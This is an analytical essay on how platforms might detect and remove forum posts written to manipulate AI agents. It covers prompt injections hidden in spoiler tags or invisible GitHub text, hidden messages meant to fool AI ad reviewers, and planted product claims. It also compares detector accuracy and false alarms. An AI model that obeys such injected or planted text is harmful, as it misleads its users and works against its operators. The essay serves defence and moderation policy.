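Agents may read payloads often even if few pages contain them, because agents return to the same popular pages and an attacker can choose to post there. The attack on Cline appears to have needed only one issue title.

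## What spam filters and moderators can detect

To stop a post like the one that appears to have started the Cline attack, a platform would have to find it among millions of harmless ones. Platforms built their filters to catch ordinary spam, mostly unwanted advertising and scams aimed at people. These filters use evidence about the account, the post's votes and its text, some of which also helps detect posts aimed at agents. The wording of an injected instruction often exposes it, but a planted claim usually looks like any other opinion, so the best evidence against it tends to be the accounts that post it.

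### Accounts and coordination

A new account with no history is the simplest warning sign. Reddit checks for suspicious signals as soon as someone creates an account, so it can act before the account posts anything, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

Groups of accounts leave more evidence than single accounts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University analysed tweets about the 2020 US election and found abnormally large spikes in Twitter account creation, which they propose as an early sign of a coordinated campaign. A similar check could expose a company that registers fifty accounts in a week to praise its own supplements. The volume of posts can also be enough to identify spam. In one day on Moltbook, two accounts posted 1,884 messages asking for upvotes and followers.

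These signals don't depend on wording, so they work as well for planted claims as for injected instructions. They fail against someone who needs only one post, or an employee who recommends the company's product from an account they have used for years. They also make honest newcomers look suspicious, such as a person who joins GitHub to report a bug.

Volunteer moderators often judge an account by reading its earlier posts. Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, and moderators have seen bot farms use the setting to avoid detection, as PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports. The setting doesn't affect Reddit's automated systems.

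In April 2026 Reddit introduced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. It also requires accounts that look automated to prove that a human runs them, and says it removes 100,000 automated accounts a day. These measures help against bot farms, but a person can pass the human check and then type a payload by hand. The label shows that an account uses software, not whether its posts target agents.

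### Fake votes

Votes affect what an agent reads because Reddit usually puts popular comments near the top of a thread, and many agents cut off the end of a long page. Social Media Today suggests that fake upvotes could be the most influential kind of manipulation, since Reddit's users vet each other's answers by voting. Removing fake votes may move a payload so far down the page that an agent never reads it.

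A payload at the end of a page can still influence an agent. In the Cornell Tech experiment, Zhang and colleagues always put their text at the end, and agents still recommended the invented products. A GitHub issue can trigger an agent without any votes, and a convincing planted claim may earn genuine votes.

### What Reddit's figures count

Reddit publishes more about its enforcement than most platforms. On 6 July 2026 it announced that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that each day Reddit was blocking 23 million spam views (times a user would otherwise have seen spam) and revoking nearly two million fake votes. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had already published both figures on 16 June, giving 23 million as the upper end.

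News outlets disagree about how to interpret Reddit's spam figures. Reddit reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, compared with the same period a year earlier according to The Star, but with the previous three months according to Engadget. Social Media Today takes the figures as evidence of a significant increase in fake activity, while The Star reports that Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools.

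Reddit did not publish how much spam its systems missed, so the figures can't show what share they catch. The figures also cover spam in general. Some of the 25,000 posts were probably marketing written for chatbots, but Reddit gave no separate count of these or of injected instructions.

Reddit's volunteer moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments from July to December 2025, including many that were off-topic or badly formatted, according to the company's summary of its transparency report. That was more than half of all removals. Software such as Automoderator, which applies rules the volunteers choose, handled 68.6% of the moderators' removals. The volunteers made the rest themselves, about 25 million in total or roughly 138,000 a day.

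### Known phrases

The cheapest way to look for injected instructions is to search for phrases that often appear in them. Khodayari and colleagues chose this method because running a language model on 1.2 billion pages would have cost too much. Across all their sources, they confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 candidates, a precision of 49%.

A forum should expect lower precision. Nearly all the matches from Censys and Shodan were real (3,312 of 3,346), but precision for Common Crawl was 43%. The researchers also counted every match in an HTTP header as real, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. Without the 5,408 header instructions from Common Crawl, precision falls to about 30%, which is a better guide for a forum because commenters can't write headers. In the GitHub search, only seven of 123 candidates survived manual review, although those researchers excluded notices against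 AI.

Security writing often causes false matches. Unit 42's report on injections includes so many examples that it opens with a notice for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not follow the commands in it. A phrase filter could flag the whole page, even though its examples are only quotations.

Phrase lists also miss new wording. To catch ordinary spam, Stack Overflow's engineers had to notice trends and update their list by hand, and they struggled to block spammers' phone numbers without also blocking programming questions about validating phone numbers (Stack Overflow, 2026).

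Stack Overflow now compares each new post with spam it recently removed. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a post whose numbers are very close to those of known spam is probably spam. The company reports that this halved the time spam stays on the site and produces very few false alarms, but it gives no error rate.

Matching posts against known examples should work well on injected instructions, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. It can also catch a planted claim that a company posts repeatedly, once someone has recognised and removed the first copy. A single fake review of a kettle has no earlier copy to match, and an honest review may closely resemble a fake one.

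### Text that readers can't see

A hidden instruction is more suspicious than a visible one, because few people have an honest reason to hide text from forum readers. In their browser check, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,939 of the instructions in ordinary page content, and 2,703 of these (92%) were hidden. The most common method of hiding them was low contrast with the background.

Most instructions in the collection were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and background data. Normally, only someone who controls the website can write there. What a commenter can hide depends on which formatting codes the platform accepts. Many comment boxes accept codes for bold text, links and quotations but discard those that change the size or colour of text.

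Some platforms let users hide text. The Comet attack hid its instructions behind Reddit's spoiler tag, and Guan attacked Copilot using text that GitHub accepts but doesn't display. Both features also have legitimate uses, such as hiding the ending of a film or putting invisible notes in a software project's issue forms to help users report bugs.

A platform can check for hidden text more easily than an outside researcher can, because it has both the text a user submitted and the page it builds from that text. It could flag any difference between the two or give agents only what a human reader would see, and neither step requires guessing the author's purpose.

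A check for hidden text would miss visible payloads. Unit 42 found that visible plain text was the most common way of delivering injections in its data, at 37.8% of cases. The check would also miss nearly every planted claim in a comment, since these are usually in plain view.

### Classifiers

A classifier based on a language model reads the whole text, so it can recognise an instruction even when the wording is new. Its main problem is false alarms.

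*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests on web pages. The researchers, several of them at the search company Perplexity, collected injections from pages that a working browser agent had read, and added some from an earlier collection. They rewrote the surrounding text to protect people's privacy and paired each page with a copy that had no injection. The test used 9,175 pairs in three text formats. The paper gives each model's accuracy and false alarms, which readers can use to calculate the share of injections it caught.

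| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 19–21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% | 14–15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–80% | 4–5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92–98% | 1–7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model the researchers trained for this job, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large general models. Checking 12 million posts a day, roughly as many as Reddit receives, would cost about $2,200 a day with the small model and between $227,000 and $2.2 million with the large ones. Most posts are shorter than a web page, so the real cost would be lower.

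The small model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same collection as the test. The clean pages may also be unusual, since each was a copy of a page where someone had placed an injection. The test is relevant to forums because about a quarter of the injections in the full collection were in user-written parts of a page. However, 96% of the injections were explicit orders, so the test gives little information about planted claims.

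The researchers built the collection from about 1.09 million different pages that the browser agent's own classifier and a set of phrase patterns had flagged over about a year of real use. Three large models then voted on each page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) received enough votes to count as real injections. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if those included every real injection, only about one in ten of its flags was correct.

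A detector that works well on one kind of text may not work well on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen small detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless texts. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that includes emails, tables and answers from Stack Overflow. It caught only 2% in AgentDojo, a benchmark made from the data that agents receive from tools such as calendars and bank accounts.

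PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, which explains much of the difference. No other detector caught more than 57% of BIPIA's injections. BIPIA is the closest of Liu's benchmarks to forum text, so a platform that chose a detector by its best published score could find that it catches far fewer injections in users' posts.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) covers AI systems that look up documents before answering. It reports that Prompt Guard, a 2024 detector from Meta, wrongly flagged 69% of harmless material, much of it documentation and how-to text. In Liu's test, the same detector flagged 5.8% of ordinary software guides, emails and web pages. The two tests may have used different settings, but how-to text is hard for any detector that looks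 for instructions. On a router repair forum, for example, users often tell each other to unplug something, and a detector has to recognize that the advice is for a person.

These detectors look for instructions, so planted claims are even harder for them to catch. ProtectAI's detector missed all the false safety warnings in the travel experiment.

### Fluent text and finished reports

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of detecting planted claims without looking for instructions to the AI. The first used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some attacks on AI systems use strings of near-gibberish, which have high perplexity.

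The researchers compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 of similar length that contained planted promotion. They tried three detectors based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and scored them by AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen planted snippet a higher suspicion score, *s*, than a randomly chosen genuine one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{planted}}>s_{\text{genuine}})$$

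A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The three detectors scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675.

Even those scores require the detector to flag *fluent* writing. The planted snippets had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, probably because a language model had written the promotion, while forum users make typing errors and leave sentences unfinished. A standard filter, which flags high perplexity, would score only about 0.325 with the best of the three measures, and would tend to delete the genuine posts and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter would penalise people who write carefully or use AI to correct their English. Detectors based on newer models might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

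The second approach looked for signs of manipulation in the agent's finished report. For each successful attack, Zhang and colleagues compared the report with one that the same agent had written on the same question without the planted text. The average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80, so the manipulated reports did not stand out.

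That comparison favours the attacker, because the clean pairs answered different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. Even then, overall similarity is unlikely to reveal one invented restaurant, which changes only a sentence or two of a long report. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with.

An agent could instead ask a language model to check each snippet before using it. Checking only snippets from large UGC platforms would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, depending on the agent, and checking every page would increase it by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted claims such a check would catch. A small trained classifier would need less computation, but they know of no labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train it on. The classifier would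 also discard some honest advice that mentions a brand.

### What volunteers notice

People who know a subject and its regular contributors can sometimes recognise a planted claim that software misses. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers found that companies had been systematically promoting their peptides and hormone treatments in the forum. The moderators then restricted posts on those subjects, which suggests they could see the pattern but could not reliably tell planted posts from honest ones.

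Stack Overflow credits much of the work behind its new spam filter to Charcoal, a group of volunteers who watch the site for spam at all hours. The filter applies earlier decisions to similar posts, so people still have to recognise new kinds of spam.

The quality of moderation varies widely. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Reddit communities with well-established structures moderate much more actively, while some others keep upvoting unreliable content. Even on Chinese Wikipedia, which has many editors, it took more than a decade for other editors to discover that one editor had written hundreds of false articles about Russian history.

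Volunteer moderators are sometimes promoters too, which gives them a reason to keep hidden advertising they should remove. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get AI tools to cite them, said in the Bloomberg story carried by The Star that some customers had benefited from creating and moderating their own subreddits.

Volunteers can catch visible injected instructions, which a hidden-text check misses. An order to an AI agent looks odd in a thread about restaurants, so a regular reader may report it quickly. Readers can't report text that the platform doesn't display, so a hidden-text check is better suited to finding it.

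### Why most alarms would be false

Rare payloads make even a good detector hard to use. As an illustration, suppose a platform receives 12 million posts a day and one in 100,000 contains a payload, which makes 120 payloads. A detector that catches 95% of them finds 114 and misses six. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless posts, it produces about 60,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is:

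$$\frac{114}{114+60{,}000}\approx 0.19\%$$

A moderator would have to read about 527 flagged posts to find one payload. The 60,000 false alarms would equal more than 40% of the removals Reddit's volunteers make by hand each day. Deleting every flagged post automatically would remove posts by thousands of innocent people.

The numbers in this example are assumptions, but the problem remains under more favourable ones. The detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 100,000 if half its flags were to be correct. The lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary text in Liu's test was 0.1%, for a newer version of Prompt Guard, which would still mean about 12,000 false alarms a day. This version caught only 10% of BIPIA's injections when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless texts.

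A platform could reduce false alarms by running the detector only on posts that already look suspicious, such as those from new accounts in threads that agents often retrieve. If one in 1,000 of those posts contained a payload, about one in six of the posts flagged by the detector in the example would contain one. But the platform would miss payloads from established accounts or in quieter threads. Running a second detector on the flagged posts would also reduce false alarms, but by less than if the two detectors' errors were independent, because they may well both flag the same harmless tutorial.

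Nobody can confidently estimate how well spam filters and moderators detect planted claims, because researchers don't know how common these claims are and have no reliable way to label them.

### When the moderator is an AI model

Reddit now uses language models to find coordinated fake behaviour. A model that moderates posts has to read them, so an attacker can write a post to manipulate the moderator as well as other agents.

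A scam page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments also contained hidden messages intended to get it past an AI ad reviewer. Unit 42 found 24 of these messages, hidden in several ways and written in several languages, so a filter that removed most of them could still have let one through to the reviewer. No such attack is known to have worked on a real ad-review system.

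A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested fifteen models twice on the same pages, once as detectors and once as agents with an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during its task, the same model correctly flagged the page when acting as a detector. An AI moderator whose task is to detect injections should be safer than those agents, but one that only checks posts for hate speech may be more exposed.

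Restricting what a moderation model can do limits the damage from a prompt injection. If the model can only label a post, a successful injection gets that post approved but doesn't give the attacker access to anything else. Fixed rules about account age or posting speed can still stop the post, because they don't depend on the model's output.

### Copies that outlast the post

Deleting a post removes it from the platform, but search engines and agents may already have stored the text. Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation, and that Reddit took some of those posts down only afterward.

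The delay before a search engine indexes a page can also help moderators, because the search engine may never store a comment that they delete within minutes. A comment that stays up for a day may remain in search results or in an agent's stored copy after the original is gone.

The speed of removal matters as well as the number of posts removed. In a passage about hate and violence, Engadget reports that Reddit now acts less than five seconds after its systems detect a violation. That interval starts at detection, and a planted claim may be online for weeks before anyone recognises it. Stack Overflow's filter avoids this delay for posts it recognises, because it can block them before publication. On GitHub, a check before publication may be the only kind that works in time, because some agents start reading as soon as a stranger opens an issue.

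## Whether platforms should remove posts aimed at agents

Even if a filter caught every post aimed at an agent, the platform would still have to decide what to do with those posts. Forums delete spam mainly because it annoys readers. But praise for an invented restaurant may annoy nobody, and readers never see hidden instructions, so that reason often doesn't apply to posts aimed at agents. The argument for removing them has to rest on other grounds, all of which are open to dispute.

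### Harm to people who never open the page

Someone who asks an agent about antivirus software may never open the forum thread behind the answer. That person won't get the chance to downvote or report a misleading comment, or to read a regular's reply calling it nonsense. The forum's readers can do these things, but they aren't the ones harmed. Hal Triedman of the Cornell Tech team told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, at a time when companies trying to manipulate those sites are putting the moderators under growing strain.

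The obvious objection to removing these posts is that the flaw lies in the agent. People have always posted bad advice on forums, and most readers know to be wary of it. Triedman's co-author Tingwei Zhang said in the same article that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost alike. Zhang thought the problem was more for AI companies to solve, since embarrassing answers hurt them. Zhang also pointed out that a moderator can't really forbid someone to recommend a restaurant just because the recommendation might mislead a language model. A better agent would also be safer on every website, including the attacker's own, while Reddit can remove posts only from its own site.

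This reply is a stronger argument against requiring platforms to search for such posts than against deleting the ones moderators have already found. If a moderator knows that a comment exists to trick agents into recommending a fake product, the agents' vulnerability to it is no reason to leave it up.

### Agents that skip user-generated content

If the agent is at fault, its developer could stop it from reading user-generated content (UGC). Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM by running all 176 questions with and without a block on the eight large UGC platforms.

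| Average per question | No block | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| UGC pages among them | 2.1 | 0 |
| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A separate language model gave the quality scores, which average its marks for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each source into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

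$$\text{diversity}=1-\overline{\cos}$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average similarity between sources. A higher result means that the sources differ more from one another.

Co-STORM did not search again to replace the missing pages, so it wrote slightly shorter reports from fewer sources. The quality score fell by only 0.04 points, or about 1%, and diversity fell by about 3%. The researchers give no margin of error for either figure, so the drop in quality may be due to chance, although the paper's abstract says that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports".

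They still call it a loss because they don't think their measures can detect what is missing. They think the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and both runs used the same model. The diversity measure doesn't fully capture what makes forum posts distinctive, such as informal language and first-person stories. They also point out that a block removes genuine community expertise along with the planted text.

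These are good reasons to distrust the scores, but they don't show that the reports got worse in ways that matter to users. A better test would check whether the advice worked, such as whether a user who followed the report managed to cancel their internet service. The effect of blocking UGC probably also depends on the subject. STORM kept finding Reddit threads and similar pages about cancelling Xfinity but hardly any about weight-loss supplements, so a developer could block UGC for medical questions without losing many sources and still allow it for questions about brunch in Detroit.

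Blocking a list of sites also leaves gaps, because strangers can write on smaller forums that aren't on the list, such as Xfinity's own. The researchers tested the block only on Co-STORM and warn that results may differ for OmniThink, which retrieves about six pages per question and so has fewer to spare. Some agents can't skip user-generated content at all, such as Cline's, whose purpose was to read issues that strangers had posted on GitHub.

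### What platforms know about accounts

An agent usually receives little more than a comment's text, while the platform can also check the account that posted it. Account information is often the best available evidence of whether a claim was planted, which is a strong reason to make platforms responsible for removing these posts.

But account data doesn't always distinguish a planted claim from an honest opinion. Companies "warm up" accounts with ordinary posts before promoting anything, and some campaigns pay real people to post, according to PPC Land (2026). A moderator of r/biohackers, the supplements forum, described the work as pattern recognition and worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong.

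404 Media reported an example from the same forum. A seemingly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks doses. After other people had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread. The suspicion of bots mattered because it concerned the accounts rather than what they posted, which a satisfied customer could have written.

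Platforms can avoid some of these judgements by banning certain conduct instead of certain claims. A rule against fake accounts or undisclosed paid promotion applies whether a recommendation is true or false, and whether its author wrote it for people or agents. Reddit already works largely this way. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has spent 20 years removing manipulated content and inauthentic accounts, and that marketing aimed at chatbots can backfire when users notice it. A conduct rule won't catch a lone customer who invents a story, but a rule against posts aimed at agents won't either, unless the customer admits writing for agents.

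### The r/biohackers restrictions

Moderators who can't separate honest posts from planted ones can restrict the whole subject. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Companies sell peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, for purposes such as building muscle and losing weight. PPC Land reports that the ban covers only standalone posts, and members can still discuss both subjects in weekly "megathreads".

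The moderators gave two reasons. Interest in peptides had grown so quickly that the forum was struggling with the number of posts, and companies were using it to influence what AI search tools recommend. One moderator objected to agencies that start a popular discussion with a vague question and then work their clients' names into the replies so that the mentions look spontaneous, but not to ordinary word-of-mouth promotion, which the moderator said "has always existed".

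The moderators also had a health reason to act, which didn't depend on AI. Some of the peptides people discuss on the forum have had no formal human trials, and teenagers ask about using them to grow taller. A teenager could read the same promotion directly, without an AI agent passing it on.

The restriction spares moderators from judging each recommendation across dozens of threads. It also makes it easier to overlook an honest member's detailed question about their own treatment, because the question now appears alongside everything else in the weekly megathread. Older threads remain in place, and AI companies have already copied much of what they contain. An agent's search could also return a megathread with several promotional comments. Neither outlet reports whether the promotion declined or AI answers improved afterwards.

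### One removal, many readers

Deleting a planted comment protects the users of every agent that would have read it later, while making one agent more sceptical protects only that agent's users. Suppose agents open a popular thread 1,000 times a day and moderators delete a planted comment after three days. Agents would have read the comment about 3,000 times by then, but deleting it would prevent about 365,000 more readings over the next year. The real benefit would be smaller, because some agents and search engines keep old copies.

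Developers might relax their own safeguards if they could count on platforms to remove posts aimed at agents. This worry has some basis, since agents already rely on moderators' judgement in the way Triedman describes. Anthropic also told the researcher Aonan Guan that its code-reviewing agent was not built to withstand prompt injection, but that answer left the people who run the tool, rather than GitHub, to deal with the problem.

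There is no good evidence that better moderation has led any developer to weaken a safeguard. A developer who relied on Reddit's moderators would still need protection on every other site that agents read, and many of those are unmoderated. The risk of complacency would be greater if a platform advertised its threads as safe for agents, because developers and users might believe it. Deleting posts without making that promise gives them much less reason to become careless.

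### Hidden text and its honest uses

Human readers lose almost nothing when a platform deletes a hidden instruction, because they couldn't see it. Even if the platform deletes invisible text by mistake, users usually won't miss it, whereas mistakenly deleting a restaurant recommendation deprives them of advice.

A rule against all injected instructions would also remove security tutorials, jokes and notices telling scrapers to keep away. This is a serious objection, but a rule covering only hidden text would avoid most of the problem. Tutorials would stay up because they have to show their examples to readers. Pranks and protective notices would be at risk only if their authors had hidden them.

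GitHub has already had to protect security research in its malware rules. It began asking users for comments on those rules in April 2021 and then adopted new ones (The Hacker News, 2021). GitHub allows "dual-use" material, which both researchers and attackers can use, because publishing it has educational value. If attackers use this material in a widespread attack, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring people to log in. GitHub removes it only as a last resort, tries to contact the owner and accepts appeals.

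A forum could treat tutorials on prompt injection in the same way. Requiring a login would also keep out agents that browse without an account, while members could still read the tutorial. GitHub makes no such allowance for the npm registry, because people go there to install code rather than study it. It would make sense to apply the same distinction to prompt injection, allowing quoted attacks in security discussions but not in issue reports that trigger agents.

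### Hidden notes in conference papers

Academic conferences have made the clearest rulings on hidden instructions. Some researchers had hidden notes in their papers telling any language model that reviewed them to be favourable. In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that this was scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares the author to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. By the same reasoning, someone who plants instructions for an agent is also at fault, even if the agent should have ignored them.

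ICML found a handful of these notes in papers it had already accepted. It let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to its oversight committee and board. Its rules for 2026 are stricter. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject everything an author has submitted after one attempt at prompt injection, even if some of the co-authors didn't know about it. Another AI conference, ICLR, treats a hidden note as collusion if it leads a language model to write a positive review. ICML's rule depends on the author's intent and ICLR's on the note's effect, and a forum moderator usually can't see either.

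ICML's 2025 statement also allowed hidden notes meant to detect reviewers who use AI, and the following year the organisers themselves put such notes in the papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that each note was an instruction for language models to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A review containing both phrases had almost certainly come from a language model.

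The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They checked each one by hand and rejected 497 papers that depended on 398 of those reviewers. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the notes more than 80% of the time. That is far above the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for plain-text instructions from the open web, probably because adding a phrase doesn't interfere with writing a review.

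These notes were useful, and they worked only because people couldn't see them. They also caused confusion at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, which used the same approach in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found a note after converting a paper to a different file format and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had written the note. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. If an expert reviewer can blame the wrong person, a volunteer moderator easily could too.

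Auer also objected that the notes treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a chatbot.

A conference such as ICML can forbid authors' hidden notes and still use its own because it controls the papers and knows which text it added. A platform could do the same by letting only its staff add hidden text and removing everyone else's. This would be harder on Wikipedia, where volunteers share the work of running the site. The editor who posted a string to stop TomWikiAssist was defending Wikipedia's rules but did not control the site as ICML's organisers controlled the papers.

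### Who earns the money and who does the work

Platforms also earn money from their reputation as a source for AI. Google and Reddit expanded their partnership in February 2024 in a deal reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and Reddit signed a separate deal with OpenAI that May, according to PPC Land. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, sells a data service for large-scale users. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta agreed to use it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026). A company that sells its users' posts as material for AI can reasonably be expected to keep out text written to deceive AI.

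Much of that work would fall to volunteers, who don't share in the money and already make more than half of Reddit's removals. Removing posts aimed at agents would add a task that does little for their own members, and moderators would have to deal with angry users whose honest posts they removed by mistake. By early 2026, reports about AI-written text were already leaving Wikipedia editors "overwhelmed," according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

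This objection is about who should do the work, and a platform with licensing income can meet part of it by paying for staff or better tools. Reddit is testing Rules Hub, a system in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules. Android Authority (2026) reports that moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. Reddit has tried the system in more than 700 communities and planned to offer it more widely later in the year. A forum could use Rules Hub to enforce a rule against orders to AI agents, since the model would look for meaning rather than particular words, but it would help much less with planted claims.

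### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI in 2026, but the rules cover AI-written text and don't address text aimed at AI agents. On 20 March, editors of the English-language site accepted a policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles. According to Adair, the earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch, and the new one had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The heise online article *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language Wikipedia adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds.

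The English policy has exceptions. Editors may use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content. They may also use one to translate if they are fluent in both languages.

Wikipedia's new policy doesn't prohibit typing a false sentence into an article by hand in the hope that agents will repeat it. Other editors can still delete the sentence under the site's older standards on reliable sources. The policy does prohibit adding a paragraph written by a chatbot, even if the paragraph is accurate and nobody meant to deceive.

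If promoters use language models to write their planted text, as the Cornell Tech researchers did in their experiment, the policy would give editors a second reason to delete it. But editors may not punish someone for style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. SiliconANGLE notes that editors should instead check whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and look at the person's recent edits. They would need the same evidence against a planted claim written by hand.

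Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the policy, told Adair that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can. That concern would also apply to an agent that planted false claims in hundreds of articles, and the policy would cover those edits because a language model wrote them.

### Rules that name prompt injection

In June 2026, GitHub's acceptable use policies did not mention prompt injection, but several general clauses would cover the worst cases. GitHub forbids using its servers to seek unauthorised access to any service, data or account, which would include posting an issue designed to steal credentials from a coding agent. It also forbids using the site to spread abuse on other platforms.

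Milder payloads are less clearly covered. GitHub bans deliberately deceptive information, but only when it is likely to harm the public interest, for instance in health or elections. False praise for a software library might not meet that condition. A separate rule against advertising in other people's projects would cover some promotion, though its examples are paid content and bulk posting.

Reddit doesn't appear to have a sitewide rule that names prompt injection either. An older version of its content policy has a general rule against breaking the site or interfering with its normal use, but that rule is a poor fit because a comment that misleads an outside agent leaves Reddit itself working normally. Reddit's measures against spam and fake accounts are more useful, but they don't settle what should happen to a genuine user who posts an instruction to AI tools as a joke.

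GitHub and Reddit can both remove a harmful post without a specific rule. GitHub keeps full discretion over enforcement, and Reddit's volunteer moderators can write their own rules. A specific rule would mainly help users, who could then tell in advance whether the platform allowed a protective notice or a quoted example. It would also give people a clear reason to report a suspicious post.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has been more explicit. In 2024 it told website owners not to attempt prompt injection against its language models and warned that it could demote offending sites in its results or remove them, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. A 2026 rewrite expanded the warning into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal. These rules are meant for people who control a whole website,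 and removing Reddit from the results over one comment would punish millions of users who had nothing to do with it.

### Measures short of removal

The least controversial alternative is to show agents only what people can see. This would have stopped the version of Guan's attack that relied on text GitHub doesn't display. GitHub would only have to decide what its own agents receive. Reddit would also have to decide whether text behind a spoiler tag counts as visible, since a reader can reveal it with a click. Agents would still receive claims planted in visible text.

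A platform could also keep new comments away from agents until moderators have had time to read them. The tools for this partly exist. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing introduced support in October 2025 for a tag that keeps part of a page out of search snippets and AI summaries, and that Google says its AI search features follow the same kind of tag. A forum could tag each new comment for a day, and members would still see it immediately.

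The delay would also hold back useful news, such as a warning about a scam that began that morning. It would have to restart whenever someone edited a post. Otherwise, the user in the cholesterol thread could have waited for it to end before adding the link. The tag works only if the company running the search respects it, and an agent that opens the thread directly may read the comment anyway.

Telling the model that a comment is new or unreviewed would be simpler than having ordinary software withhold it, but probably less reliable, because the model may not act on the warning. When Bi and colleagues warned agents about planted content, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed fewer invented brands, but GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed just as many.

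Removal notices would deal with the copies that remain after a platform deletes a post. A platform that licenses its data knows which companies receive it, so it could send them a list of deleted posts and ask them to delete their copies. Reddit, for example, could reach the makers of several widely used AI products by notifying only Google and OpenAI. The platform would also have to tell licensees when it restored a post after an appeal. Notices wouldn't reach agents that collect pages without a licence, and deleting a stored copy doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it in training.

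The closest precedent for labelling user-generated content is "nofollow", a tag for links. Spammers had been filling blog comments with links to their own websites because search engines treated each link as a recommendation. *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam* (Hicks, 2005) reports that Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blogging company Six Apart agreed to support the tag in January 2005. Blog software could now add it to links in comments, and the search engines would give those links no credit. Google wanted spammers to "get no benefit" from posting them, according to its announcement, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry*.

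Spam comments continued anyway, because posting one took almost no effort and a link could still attract human visitors. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for website owners because most were off topic or spam. Seltzer (2005), in *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?*, had more success on his own blogs by requiring visitors to type the text in a picture, which made posting harder instead of lowering the reward.

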